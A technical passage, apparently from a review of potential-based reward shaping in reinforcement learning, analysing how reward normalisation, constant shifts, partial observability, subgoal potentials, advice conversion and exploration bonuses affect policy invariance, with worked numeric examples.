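The last part depends on the path. For example, if the agent enters a state of potential 10 while σ is 1 and leaves it when σ is 1.25, it gains 10 and loses only 8 (ignoring the discount). The agent therefore gains reward by passing through high-potential states while σ is rising, and loses reward by doing so while σ is falling.

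If σ only rises or only falls during an episode, the leftover is at most the largest potential times the difference between 1/σ at the start and at the end. A divisor based on all the data since the start of training changes quickly at first and then settles, so the returns are most distorted early in training, when the agent depends most on the shaping rewards. When the divisor changes by only 0.1 per cent in an episode, the leftover is at most about 0.1 per cent of the scaled potential.

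The moving divisor also affects the critic. Suppose the critic has correctly learned (V − Φ)/σ_old, and the divisor then changes to σ_new. Substituting this into the temporal-difference error gives

δ′ = δ/σ_old + (r + F)(1/σ_new − 1/σ_old).

The second term is 0 on almost every step of a sparse task without shaping, because r is 0, but it is rarely 0 once shaping is added. If σ rises from 1 to 1.25, a step with F = 3 that should look neutral gets an error of −0.6, and a step back with F = −3 gets +0.6. Until the critic adjusts, these errors train the actor to move away from promising states. This is why Khabibullaev and Dandekar call their critic identity only approximate when the program normalises rewards.

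### What VecNormalize does

They used VecNormalize, a wrapper in Stable-Baselines3 that processes the rewards of several parallel environments. In its default settings, it does the following at each training step:

1. For each environment, it multiplies a running total by 0.99 and adds the new reward.
2. It updates its estimate of the variance of these totals.
3. It divides the reward by the square root of that variance plus 0.00000001.
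4. It clips the result to the range from −10 to 10.

When an episode ends for any reason, the running total for that environment resets to 0. VecNormalize keeps a mean of the totals to compute their variance, but it does not subtract a mean from the reward.

The divisor is thus the spread of discounted totals of past rewards. According to a comment in *reward scaling*, research code with a similar class, the sum of future rewards would be preferable but is not yet available, so the code assumes that past rewards have similar statistics. Potentials do not fully cancel in these backward totals. Older rewards count for less, so the potential added on arriving in a state has γ² times the weight of the potential subtracted on leaving it, and with γ = 0.99 about 2 per cent of each potential remains. The divisor therefore depends on which states the agent has been visiting. The wrapper's own γ affects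 only the divisor, so a mismatch with the learner's γ does not by itself break the telescoping.

In a sparse task, the scaled reward can exceed the limit of 10. If an unshaped agent receives its first reward, a 1, after 10,000 steps, the standard deviation of the totals is about 0.01. Dividing by it turns the reward into 100, and clipping reduces that to 10. With shaping, the potentials already make the totals vary. If their standard deviation is 0.2, the same reward becomes 5. An experiment that compares shaped and unshaped agents under VecNormalize therefore also compares two different sizes of task reward, at least until successes are common.

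For the same reason, when shaping accounts for most of the spread, doubling Φ also doubles the divisor. The normalised shaping rewards stay about the same, and the normalised task reward is halved. A designer who doubles Φ to strengthen the shaping mostly weakens the task reward instead. The optimal policy is unaffected as long as the divisor stays constant and no normalised reward exceeds the clipping limit.

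The drift in scaling is intentional. In Stable-Baselines3's *Assert that the VecNormalize wrapper handles the new truncations correctly* (2022), a developer writes that the scaling is meant "to evolve with the agent performance". A programmer who wants exact telescoping can let the wrapper collect statistics for a while and then set its training flag to false. This fixes the divisor but also freezes the statistics used to normalise observations. The programmer can raise the clipping limit separately.

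### Subtracting a mean or adding a constant

Gymnasium and lagom, a smaller library, have similar reward-scaling wrappers. According to lagom's documentation, subtracting the mean would alter the shape of the reward and might make performance worse.

Suppose a program adds a constant c to every reward. A potential that has the same value in every state, Φ = c/(γ − 1), produces a shaping reward of γΦ − Φ = (γ − 1)Φ = c. Adding c is therefore potential-based shaping, and in a task that never ends it raises the return of every policy by c/(1 − γ). But in a task with terminal states, the potential there has to be zero, so the last step should earn 0 − Φ = c/(1 − γ) instead of c. A program that adds c on every step leaves out most of this amount, and the total it adds to an episode of T steps is

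c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ),

which grows in size with T. A positive constant rewards long episodes and a negative one rewards short episodes.

Suppose an agent is 20 steps from a goal worth 1 and next to a pit that ends the episode with no reward, and γ is 0.99.

| Constant added | Return for the pit | Return for the goal | Return for never finishing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 | goal |
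| −0.5 | −0.50 | −8.28 | −50 | pit |
| +0.5 | 0.50 | 9.93 | 50 | never finish |
| −0.5, and −50 on the last step | −50 | −49.17 | −50 | goal |

The last row follows the zero rule, and all three returns fall by 50. If an episode stops at a time limit and the learner bootstraps from the final state, the last step should receive the ordinary c, because the potential of that state is not set to zero.

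Subtracting the mean reward shifts every reward by the same constant. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, every step gives a reward of −1 until the car reaches the top. The mean is therefore −1, and subtracting it makes every reward 0, which leaves the agent with nothing to learn from.

Centring can also cancel the effect of the correct discount in F. In the earlier example of an agent next to a goal at a potential of 10, finishing was better only because waiting earned −0.1 per step. If the agent has spent nearly all its time in such states, the mean reward is about −0.1. Subtracting this mean makes waiting worth 0 and finishing −8.9, so the agent waits, as it did when the programmer left γ out of the shaping reward.

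### Sun and colleagues' reward shifts

Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, added constants to rewards on purpose. They state that replacing r with kr + b, with k > 0, leaves the optimal policy unchanged because it multiplies every Q-value by k and adds b/(1 − γ). In their account, a positive shift is equivalent to starting the learner with lower value estimates, which makes it more cautious, and a negative shift is equivalent to starting it with higher ones, which makes it explore more. They used shifts to produce both effects.

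The term b/(1 − γ) applies only when the episode never ends. If an action leads to the end of the episode after N steps, the shift adds only b(1 − γ^N)/(1 − γ), and N can differ between actions. Müller and Kudenko pointed this out in 2025. They equated a constant shift of c with shaping by the potential c/(γ − 1) and noted that Sun and colleagues had left out the requirement that the potential be zero in terminal states. Without that requirement, the shift can change the optimal policy. Park, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming*, limit their claim that such shifts don't affect their method to cases "in continuing tasks".

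Sun and colleagues tested their claim in a grid world with a reward of 1 at the goal. A negative shift sped up Q-learning, and the agent still learned a nearly optimal policy. But this test could not have revealed the problem, because the agent could only finish by reaching the goal, and the quickest route is best with or without a cost per step.

The missing condition also makes their other results harder to interpret. In one set of experiments, agents learned to control simulated robots from 10,000 recorded steps, without acting themselves. Adding a positive constant, usually 8, to each reward improved the results in all the tests, and adding a negative constant made them worse. Sun and colleagues attribute this to more cautious value estimates. In the standard versions of the Hopper and Walker tasks, though, an episode ends when the robot falls. With γ = 0.99, an extra 8 per step makes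 staying upright forever worth up to 800 more, while a negative constant makes falling more attractive. This change in the task would affect the results in the same direction as more cautious value estimates.

The same ambiguity affects the opposite case. A shift of −0.5 helped DQN in Mountain Car and four grid navigation tasks, all of which reward the agent for reaching a goal. The shift may have encouraged exploration, as Sun and colleagues argue, but it also penalized every step before the goal. Repeating these experiments with the corrected last step would separate the two effects.

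### Shaping before or after normalisation

In Stable-Baselines3, shaping usually comes before normalisation. VecNormalize wraps the whole set of parallel environments, so a shaping wrapper around a single environment adds F before VecNormalize processes the reward. The moving divisor and the clipping therefore both apply to F.

If the program instead normalises the task reward first and then adds F, the learner receives R/σ_t + F. The potentials cancel exactly, however much σ_t changes, because F is not rescaled. Shaping therefore adds no distortion to the normalised task. If the program also subtracts a mean, the bias towards short or long episodes remains, because it comes from the task reward.

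The reverse order has a practical drawback because the designer chose Φ in the units of the original reward, but the learner's values are in units of R/σ_t. If σ_t is 0.1, a goal worth 1 becomes worth 10, and a potential that matched the true values is ten times too small. The strength of the shaping relative to the reward therefore changes with σ_t. This doesn't change the optimal policy for any given σ_t, but it may change how fast the agent learns. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* keeps its bonus in proportion to the rewards by multiplying it by the average size of the clipped rewards in the current batch. If a designer did this with F, the multiplier would vary from batch to batch, and the potentials would again fail to cancel wherever a trajectory crosses from one batch to the next.

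A third option is to leave the rewards unchanged and normalise inside the learner. Van Hasselt and colleagues' method, Pop-Art, has the network predict a normalised value g, which the program converts to the real value σg + μ. Whenever σ and μ change, the program adjusts the network's last layer so that the real value stays the same. If σ = 2, μ = 10 and g = 3, the real value is 16. If the statistics then change to σ = 4 and μ = 12, the adjusted layer outputs g = 1, and the real value is still 16. The rewards stay in their original units, so each potential is added to the return and subtracted from it at the same scale. On Atari, Pop-Art made clipping unnecessary without lowering overall performance.

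Park and colleagues normalise at a still later stage. When they update the policy, they divide by the average size of the advantage, Q − V, which measures how much better an action is than the critic's value for the state. Shaping leaves this difference unchanged once the critic is accurate, whereas dividing by the size of Q, as an older method does, would let the potential affect the scale of the updates. (Normalising within groups of language-model samples raises different problems.)

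### What experiments have measured

The algebra shows that these leftovers exist, but not how much they change trained agents' behaviour. Van Hasselt and colleagues and *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* tested agents with and without clipping, but neither used potential-based shaping. Müller and Kudenko varied the potential but not reward normalisation.

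Khabibullaev and Dandekar come closest, since they combined exact potential-based shaping with VecNormalize. Some of their agents got stuck in loops and never learned the task. They list the scale of the shaping rewards under VecNormalize and a critic whose input covers too little of the map to learn V − Φ as possible causes, but they tested neither. They used the same normalisation in all 160 runs, so its effect cannot be determined from their data. A direct test would compare the same shaped agent trained with a moving divisor, with a frozen divisor, and with F added after the division.

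## 2016 to 2026: agents that see only part of the state

Khabibullaev and Dandekar give their grid-world agent a view of only 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 cells, but their program computes the potential from the whole map. The 1999 theorem covers policies that choose actions from the full state, so it does not directly apply to such an agent. The potentials still telescope, so the ranking of policies does not change. Learning is harder for the critic, however, because two places with different potentials can give the critic the same observation.

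### Observations, beliefs and memory

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the agent receives an observation instead of the state. The model adds a set of possible observations and the probability of each one in each state. One observation can fit several states, so remembering the past can help the agent tell them apart. For example, an agent that remembers turning left at the entrance may know which of two identical corridors it is in.

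An agent can use the past by keeping a belief. *Information Particle Filter Tree* (Fischer and Taş, 2020) defines a belief as the probability distribution over the current state, given the starting distribution and every action and observation so far. The agent updates it with Bayes' theorem. Suppose a treasure is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door, and a sensor reports the correct door 80 per cent of the time. After one report of "left", the agent gives the left door a probability of 0.8. After a second report of "left", the probability is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94.

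The belief contains everything in the history that helps to predict the future, so a POMDP is equivalent to an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs. Exact beliefs take a lot of computation in large tasks, so many deep-learning agents instead use a network with memory or choose each action from the current observation alone. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agent does the latter, which means its policy is memoryless.

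### Potentials over beliefs

In the belief MDP, a potential Φ(b) assigns a number to each belief, and the shaping reward is γΦ(b′) − Φ(b). The theorem applies under the same conditions as before. *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (2022) studies an agent looking for the source of an odour. It compares the freedom to add such a term to gauge invariance in physics, where different mathematical descriptions give the same predictions.

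In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs* (2013), Eck, Soh and colleagues suggested that a belief potential could average the potentials of the possible states, measure how certain the agent is, or rank some beliefs above others so that the agent completes one part of a job before the next.

Averaging the potentials of the possible states does little to encourage an agent to gather information. Suppose two equally likely states have potentials of 8 and 2, so the belief has a potential of 5. A perfect sensor moves the potential to 8 or 2 with equal probability, so the average is still 5 and, apart from the effect of the discount, the expected shaping reward for using the sensor is zero.

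A potential based on certainty does reward the agent for looking. Fischer and Taş use negative entropy. Entropy measures uncertainty, and for two possibilities it is 1 bit at 50/50, about 0.47 bits at 90/10 and 0 when the agent is sure. Without discounting, a report that moves the belief from 50/50 to 90/10 therefore earns a shaping reward of 0.53. They chose this potential because the true optimal value also tends to be highest where the agent is nearly certain, since better information allows better decisions.

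Researchers have tried shaping rewards based on the entropy of the agent's belief both with and without the discount factor γ, since the plain difference in entropy is closer to the usual idea of information gain. Leaving out γ loses the guarantee of policy invariance. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.95 has 1 bit of uncertainty about something irrelevant to its task, and a sensor would remove that uncertainty but carries a penalty of 0.5. With correct shaping, using the sensor immediately earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while never using it earns 0.05 per step, for a discounted total of 1, so the agent ignores the sensor. Without γ in the shaping reward, using the sensor still earns 0.5 but never using it earns 0, so the agent uses the sensor even though the information is useless.

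The correct formula can give the same wrong answer if the agent doesn't plan far enough ahead. Over three steps, leaving the sensor alone earns only 1 − 0.95³ = 0.14, which is less than 0.5. The agent would have to plan at least 14 steps ahead to choose to leave it alone.

### Planning to a limited depth

Planners for POMDPs usually search to a limited depth. An online planner considers the actions it could take and the observations it could receive over the next h steps, carries out the best first action, then plans again from the new belief. The number of possible futures grows exponentially with h, so a planner that has to act in real time keeps h small and misses rewards that lie just beyond it. Eck and colleagues used shaping to make up for this without searching deeper.

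Every plan starts from the same belief, so shaping can affect the planner's choice only through the boundary term γ^h Φ(b_h), where b_h is the belief at the end of the plan. This term acts as an estimate of the rewards beyond the planning depth.

An agent in a grid can leave now for a reward of 10, or first walk to a valuable rock. The second route earns 10 for the rock on the third step and 10 for leaving on the fifth, a discounted total of 17.2 with γ = 0.95. A planner with a depth of two finds no reward on this route, so it chooses to leave now. If the belief after two steps towards the rock has a potential of 15, the planner values the route at 0.95² × 15 = 13.5 and goes to the rock. Setting the final potential to zero would remove this estimate, and the planner would again choose to leave now.

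Eck and colleagues tested this on RockSample, a standard problem and the source of the example above. The agent moves around a grid containing rocks of unknown quality and can check a rock with a sensor before sampling it. It earns 10 for sampling a good rock or leaving the grid, and loses 10 for sampling a bad rock. The planner searched every possible future up to each depth, so the comparison did not depend on which futures it explored.

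One potential measured the agent's certainty about the rocks. A second was higher when the agent was near a rock of uncertain quality, because the sensor is more accurate at close range. A third, NoExit, discouraged the agent from leaving before it had formed confident beliefs about all the rocks.

At the shortest depths, all three versions earned more of the original reward than the planner without shaping, and none did significantly worse at any depth. NoExit did much better than the unshaped planner. Without shaping, a short-sighted agent took the certain reward of 10 for leaving whenever it could. NoExit was designed to prevent this mistake, so its result shows how useful a well-chosen estimate can be, but not how easy it would be to find one for another problem.

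### Invariance as the horizon grows

A poor estimate can make the planner perform worse. Suppose the agent stands at the exit with nothing left to collect, but its current belief has a potential of 15, and leaving ends the episode at a potential of 0. The planner calculates a value of 10 for leaving and 15γ^h for waiting until the end of the plan. Both values omit the starting potential, which is the same for each option.

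| Planning depth h | Value of waiting | Value of leaving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.5 | 10 | wait |
| 5 | 11.6 | 10 | wait |
| 7 | 10.5 | 10 | wait |
| 8 | 9.95 | 10 | leave |
| 20 | 5.4 | 10 | leave |

The planner starts again after every step, so at a depth of seven or less it waits each time and never leaves. At greater depths the boundary term is too small to reverse the choice, which is why the 2016 theorem by Eck et al. requires the horizon to approach infinity.

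Grześ called this result complementary to his own zero rule, which works at any horizon, and accepted that planners need a non-zero final potential. Under his rule, shaping doesn't change the best h-step plan, which is right if the task ends after h steps. In the rock example, with a depth of two, the best plan is therefore still the short-sighted one of leaving at once. Eck and his co-authors want shaping to move the planner away from that plan, and accept that a bad potential may mislead it until h is large.

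The same limit applies to Fischer and Taş's guarantee, which they state for infinite-horizon problems. Their planner simulates futures and represents each belief by a small set of weighted sample states, 20 in their experiments, which gives a crude estimate of the entropy. But within one simulated path, the planner uses the same samples to add the potential on arrival and to subtract it on the next step, so the errors cancel along with the potentials until the path ends. They report that rewarding information gain greatly improved performance on problems where the agent must gather information to act well.

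### The ranking of memoryless policies

An agent without beliefs still moves through a sequence of real states that it can't see. Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that the telescoping identity holds on each such sequence, however the agent chose its actions, so shaping still shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount. The potential can therefore depend on a map that the agent never sees. Shaping doesn't change which memoryless policy is best, provided that the end of the episode follows the rules for terminal states and time limits.

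The guarantee applies to the average return from the start, because a memoryless agent may have no policy that is best in every hidden state. Suppose an agent starts in one of two rooms that look identical and has one action before the episode ends. In room A, which occurs 70 per cent of the time, going left earns 1. In room B, going right earns 1. The best memoryless policy is to go left, which earns 0.7 on average, against 0.3 for going right. If room A has a potential of 0 and room B a potential of 50, shaping subtracts an average of 15 from both choices, so left is still better, at −14.3 against −14.7.

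Left is still better by 0.4, but the learner now has to average over many more episodes to detect that difference. Returns are about 50 lower in room B than in room A, and a critic that can't tell the rooms apart can't correct for this. A large potential computed from hidden information can therefore slow learning just by adding noise to the returns.

The argument also assumes that the policy has the same inputs with and without shaping. Some agents with memory receive the previous reward as an input. If that reward includes F, they may be able to infer hidden information from it during training and lose that information when the designer removes the shaping. Adding F only to the reward that the learner uses for its updates avoids the problem.

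### What a critic with a limited view has to learn

A critic that observes the full state cancels the potential by learning V − Φ. A critic that sees only the observation o must assign the same value to every hidden state in which the agent receives o. If it learns from complete returns, that value settles at V̄(o) − Φ̄(o), where the bars denote averages over those states, weighted by how often the current policy visits them.

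When the critic bootstraps, a step from s to s′, with observations o and o′, gives it the target

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ(V̄(o′) − Φ̄(o′)).

For shaping to have no effect, this should equal the unshaped target, r + γV̄(o′), minus Φ̄(o). The difference between the two is

γ(Φ(s′) − Φ̄(o′)) − (Φ(s) − Φ̄(o)).

If the potential depends only on what the critic sees, both brackets are zero and the cancellation is exact. Otherwise, the second bracket still averages to zero over all visits to o, by the definition of Φ̄(o). The first bracket may not, because the previous observation and action may indicate which hidden state lies behind o′, and then the average of Φ(s′) after this particular step differs from Φ̄(o′). If the critic sees the whole history, its average already accounts for that information, so the first bracket also averages to zero and only noise remains.

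A small task with two identical corridors shows how this can change a decision. From the start, going left earns 1 and leads to corridor X, while going right earns 0 and leads to corridor Y. The next step ends the episode with no further reward. The start and X have a potential of 0, Y has a potential of 4, and γ is 0.9. The learner compares the two actions by adding each one's immediate reward to the critic's discounted estimate for the corridor it leads to.

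| How the learner values the actions | Left | Right | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original return | 1 | 0 | left |
| Complete shaped return | 1 | 0 | left |
| One-step estimate, equal visits to X and Y | −0.8 | 1.8 | right |
| One-step estimate, once the agent always goes right | −2.6 | 0 | right |
| One-step estimate, critic that remembers the first action | 1 | 0 | left |

With equal visits, the critic values the corridor at −2, the average of 0 and −4, so going right seems to be worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. As the agent goes right more often, the critic's estimate falls towards −4. This lowers the apparent value of both actions equally, so going right still seems better by 2.6, and more training doesn't correct the mistake. Every shaping reward in this example follows the formula, and the complete returns are correct.

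A critic with a limited view makes errors of this kind even without shaping, and a good potential can correct them. Suppose instead that the immediate rewards are 0, and that corridor X ends with a reward of 10 and Y with nothing. An unshaped one-step learner with equal visits values both actions at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and has no basis for choosing between them. With potentials of 10 in X and 0 in Y, it values left at 9 and right at 0, which are the true values, because the hidden potential supplies the information the critic lacked. Khabibullaev and Dandekar say that a smaller view makes the potential more informative to the learner but also makes V − Φ harder to learn. Their experiment with two view sizes detected no difference in the benefit of shaping.

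PPO depends less on a single bootstrapped step, because it usually mixes estimates over different numbers of steps. The setting λ controls the mixture, from one-step estimates at 0 to complete returns at 1. At λ = 0.95, the value that Khabibullaev and Dandekar used, only a twentieth of the error in the first corridor example remains, and left is ahead by 0.82. But the error builds up when the agent stays in places it can't tell apart. With γ = 0.99, if a corridor remains ambiguous for 20 steps, about 59 per cent of the difference between the hidden potential and its average enters the estimate. Raising λ reduces the error but makes the estimates noisier, while giving the critic some memory addresses the cause.

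### Potentials that count subgoals

A potential can also depend on information that the agent once had but did not keep. In *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Okudo and Yamada (2021) asked ten people, none of them experts in choosing subgoals, to name places that an agent should pass on the way to a goal. Each person named two for a map of four rooms and two for a pinball game.

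The obvious way to use such advice is to give the subgoals a high potential and everywhere else a low one. The agent then earns a reward for entering a doorway and loses it again on the next step. Okudo and Yamada instead let the potential depend on h, the list of states visited so far:

Φ(h) = η × (number of subgoals reached in order),

where η is a number that the designer chooses. The potential now stays high after the agent has passed through the doorway. With η = 1 and γ = 0.99, reaching the first subgoal earns 0.99, each step after that costs 0.01, and reaching the second earns 0.98.

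Their proof of policy invariance follows the usual route. Each history has one successor on a given trajectory, so the potentials telescope and the return from any point changes by −Φ(h), which does not depend on the next action. The last line of the proof is

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(h).

This shows that shaping preserves the order of the actions after any given history. But the left side of the equation has one value for each state and action, while the right side can have several, because the agent can reach the same state through different histories. The equation is correct if Q′ also depends on the history h. A learner that sees only the current state cannot represent such a Q′, and for that learner the number of subgoals reached is a hidden state.

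The resulting error can make a subgoal look valuable in itself. Suppose the first subgoal is a doorway, and the agent can also reach the cell behind it through another door. If only 10 per cent of visits to that cell come after the agent has reached the subgoal, the learner subtracts an average potential of 0.1 there, although the potential is 1 for an agent that has come through the doorway. With γ = 0.99, a one-step learner then overvalues the doorway by 0.89 and the step into it by 0.88. In a task with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, this error could lead the agent to take a long detour through the doorway.

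Adding the number of subgoals reached to the learner's input fixes this. With two subgoals in a fixed order, each state becomes three, one for each possible count. The potential is then an ordinary function of this larger state, and the 1999 theorem applies directly.

Okudo and Yamada prove their result for trajectories that never stop, but their pseudocode applies the formula until termination without the usual correction of setting the last potential to zero. This can change which route is best. For example, with a goal worth 1 and a discount of 0.99, a direct route of 20 steps that misses both subgoals is worth 0.83 before shaping, and a route of 30 steps that passes through them is worth 0.75. Shaping adds a boundary term of 2 × 0.99^30 = 1.48 to the longer route, which raises its value to 2.23, while the direct route stays at 0.83. This reversal can't happen if every route to the goal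 passes through the subgoals, though the boundary term would still add a reward for finishing early.

*Reward Shaping with Dynamic Trajectory Aggregation* (2021), by the same authors, treats the number of subgoals reached as a simplified state z, learns a value V(z) during training and uses it as the potential, so the designer no longer has to choose η. The paper relies on Devlin and Kudenko's result for potentials that change over time to establish policy invariance. However, the program does not meet that result's condition, because it updates V(z) when the agent reaches a subgoal, before it computes the shaping reward for that step. If the update raises V(z) from 0.50 to 0.55, the agent loses 0.05 more on leaving z than it gained on arriving. The mismatch shrinks as V(z) settles, and storing the value used on arrival would remove it, but the learner would still need the number of subgoals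 reached in its input.

Both papers report that their methods learned more efficiently than the alternatives in the four rooms, the pinball game and a task where a robot picks up an object. The methods can learn faster despite the errors described here, particularly when people place the subgoals on a good route, because overvaluing a subgoal then pushes the agent in the right direction.

### Giving the hidden state to the critic

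Shaping passes hidden information to the learner through the reward, whereas an asymmetric actor-critic method passes it directly to the critic. The critic receives the full state but is needed only during training, while the actor receives only its observations. Khabibullaev and Dandekar compare the two approaches and cite conflicting findings on asymmetric critics. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025) showed that the extra information can help, but Baisero and Amato (2022) showed that such a critic can give biased estimates under partial observability.

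The bias can arise when the actor has a memory and the critic sees only the state. Suppose a treasure worth 1 is behind the left door, and a sign shows which door to open. The agent succeeds every time if it has read the sign and half the time if it hasn't. If reading the sign doesn't change the state, the critic assigns the same value in both cases, somewhere between 0.5 and 1, and so gives the actor no incentive to read it. A critic that sees both the state and the agent's history can distinguish the two cases.

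A memoryless actor doesn't have this problem, because its future behaviour depends on the state and not on what it has seen before. For an agent like Khabibullaev and Dandekar's, a critic that sees the full state could therefore learn the correct values, and could learn V − Φ exactly for any potential computed from that state. In the first corridor example, it would assign −4 to Y and 0 to X, and the learner would correctly go left.

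An asymmetric critic needs no guess from the designer, but it learns its values from the rewards, so in a sparse task it has nothing to learn from until the agent first reaches the goal. A potential gives the learner a signal from the first step. A designer who trains a memoryless agent can use both, with the potential guiding the early episodes and the full-state critic learning to cancel it.

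## 2015 to 2025: exploration bonuses recast as potentials

Designers often find it easier to specify a reward for the behaviour they want than to give every state a potential. Many also want to encourage exploration with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Neither kind of reward normally comes from a potential, so the 1999 theorem does not cover it. From 2015 on, researchers tried to convert such rewards into a form that keeps the theorem's guarantee. The first general method contained an error that nobody reported in print for five years.

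### Advice turned into a potential

In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015), Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues took any reward R† that an expert might offer as advice and looked for a potential whose shaping reward would equal it. In their 20-by-20 grid, with the goal at the bottom right, the advice was a reward of 1 for each move right or down.

Their program learns this potential during training, as a second value function Φ(s, a) for the reward −R†. Once Φ has settled, it satisfies the Bellman equation for the agent's policy, Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′, a′)]. Moving the terms around gives

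γE[Φ(s′, a′)] − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a),

so the shaping reward equals the expert's advice on average.

This potential depends on the action as well as the state, so shaping no longer shifts the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan had allowed such potentials in 2003, provided the agent adds Φ(s, a) back to its Q-values before choosing an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues summed the shaping rewards from the first step and concluded that the agent had to add back the initial potential Φ_0, so no correction seemed necessary if Φ started at 0 everywhere.

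Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, repeated the sum from an arbitrary step t and obtained

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ_t(s, a).

The right correction is therefore the current potential, Φ_t, and Φ_0 is correct only for the first step. After that, Φ_t differs between actions and biases the agent's choices. By then −Φ_t is approaching the total advice the agent expects to collect, so the agent ranks actions by task reward plus advice, as if the designer had added R† to the reward.

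The 2015 experiments used only helpful advice. Over 100 episodes in the grid, an agent that received R† directly got worse because it found a loop that gave more reward than the goal. The agent with the converted advice learned faster than an unshaped one. The two treatments become equal only after Φ has converged, which may be why the experiments did not reveal the problem.

Behboudian and colleagues tested bad advice in a two-by-two grid, with γ = 0.3, a reward of 1 at the goal and advice of 1 for each move away from it. An agent beside the goal can enter it for a reward of 1. If it instead steps away, returns and repeats this forever, the discounted advice adds up to 1 + 0.3² + 0.3⁴ + …, or about 1.10. In 50 runs, the 2015 method did not converge to the optimal policy, and more exploration did not help. Adding back Φ_t fixed this.

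But the corrected method also learned more slowly than an unshaped agent when the advice was good. Helpful advice pushes Φ further below zero during training. Suppose Φ was −0.5 for the advised action when the program computed the shaping reward and has since fallen to −0.8. The Q-value then contains a bonus of 0.5 from shaping, and the agent subtracts 0.8, so it values the advised action 0.3 lower than it would without advice.

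Behboudian and colleagues' remedy, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), keeps the advice out of the reward. The agent learns Q from the task's own reward and picks the action with the highest Q − ξΦ. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0, after which the advice has no influence. PIES reached the optimum with bad advice and sped up learning with good advice, both in a larger grid and in a task of balancing a pole on a cart. However, in the small grid they used C = 5 for the bad advice and C = 50 for the good, and a designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't choose C this way.

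### Rewards for novelty

Exploration bonuses are a form of intrinsic motivation, which rewards an agent for novelty, surprise or control over its surroundings. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the total reward as the task's reward plus η times the intrinsic reward, where the designer may reduce the scaling factor η over time.

The simplest bonus is based on visit counts, giving α for the first visit to a state, α/2 for the second, α/3 for the third and so on. For tasks with too many states to count, random network distillation (RND) trains one neural network to predict the output of another, whose weights are random and fixed, and uses the prediction error as the bonus. The error is large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks as they are repeated.

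Exploration bonuses depend on what the agent has already seen, so the same step from s to s′ earns different amounts at different times. The 1999 theorem concerns rewards that depend only on a single transition. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) distinguishes bonuses that reset every episode from those that depend on everything the agent has seen in training, as RND's does. A bonus based on visit counts also fails to cancel around a loop, because an agent that steps back and forth between two cells collects a positive bonus each time.

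Such bonuses can change what the agent should do. In 2018, Burda and colleagues put a screen with flashing random images into a maze, and an agent rewarded for surprise stayed to watch it. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) proves a similar result for a count-based bonus. The agent can either make an informative inspection or keep running a display that produces many different labels. When the scoring horizon is at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises the bonus skips the inspection.

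A milder effect is that the agent may delay finishing to collect more bonuses. Suppose an agent beside a goal worth 1 has just entered its cell for the first time, with α = 0.02 and γ = 0.995. Waiting one step loses 0.005 by delaying the goal, but earns a bonus of 0.01 for a second visit to the cell. A second wait earns 0.0067, and a third breaks even, so the agent does best to wait twice before finishing. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, each wait loses about 0.01 and earns at most 0.0025, so the agent should finish at once.

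### Every bonus as a difference of potentials

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a way to convert these bonuses without learning a potential. Let F_t be the bonus at step t, and let U_t be the discounted sum of all bonuses from step t to the end of the episode. By definition U_t = F_t + γU_{t+1}, so

F_t = U_t − γU_{t+1}.

If Φ_t = −U_t, the right-hand side is γΦ_{t+1} − Φ_t, so every bonus is already a difference of potentials. The program does not need to compute the potential, because it only has to add F_t to the reward.

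This potential is also zero at the end of an episode, when no bonuses remain, so it satisfies Grześ's rule. It still changes the optimal policy, because shaping shifts the value of an action by −Φ_t = U_t, the bonuses yet to come, and those depend on what the agent does now. Forbes and colleagues therefore require that, in an episode of N steps, the expected value of

γ^(N−t) Φ_N − Φ_t

be the same for every action the agent could take at step t. With an ordinary potential, each term meets this requirement separately. Here each term may depend on the action, as long as the dependence cancels in the sum.

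Their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), achieves this by changing only the last potential, from 0 to −U_0/γ^N. The agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step, when in place of a bonus it receives

−(F_0/γ^(N−1) + F_1/γ^(N−2) + … + F_{N−2}/γ).

On the last step of an episode, the program subtracts every earlier bonus, each divided by γ once for each step since the agent received it. The division offsets the discounting. In an episode of four steps with γ = 0.9 and bonuses of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 on the first three, the bonuses total 1.75, and the last step subtracts 1/0.729 + 0.5/0.81 + 0.25/0.9 = 2.27. Discounted to the start, the bonuses total 1 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 1.65 and the subtracted amount is 0.729 × 2.27 = 1.65, so the two cancel.

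Halfway through the episode, the discounted sum of the remaining shaping rewards is always minus the adjusted total of past bonuses. The adjustment divides each bonus by the discount factor, 0.9, once for every step since the agent received it. After the first two bonuses in the example, the adjusted total is 1/0.81 + 0.5/0.9 = 1.79. If the agent now receives a bonus of 0.25, the final deduction grows by just enough to cancel it, and if it receives no bonus, the deduction is smaller. Either way, the remaining shaping rewards sum to −1.79, so they give no reason to prefer one action to another.

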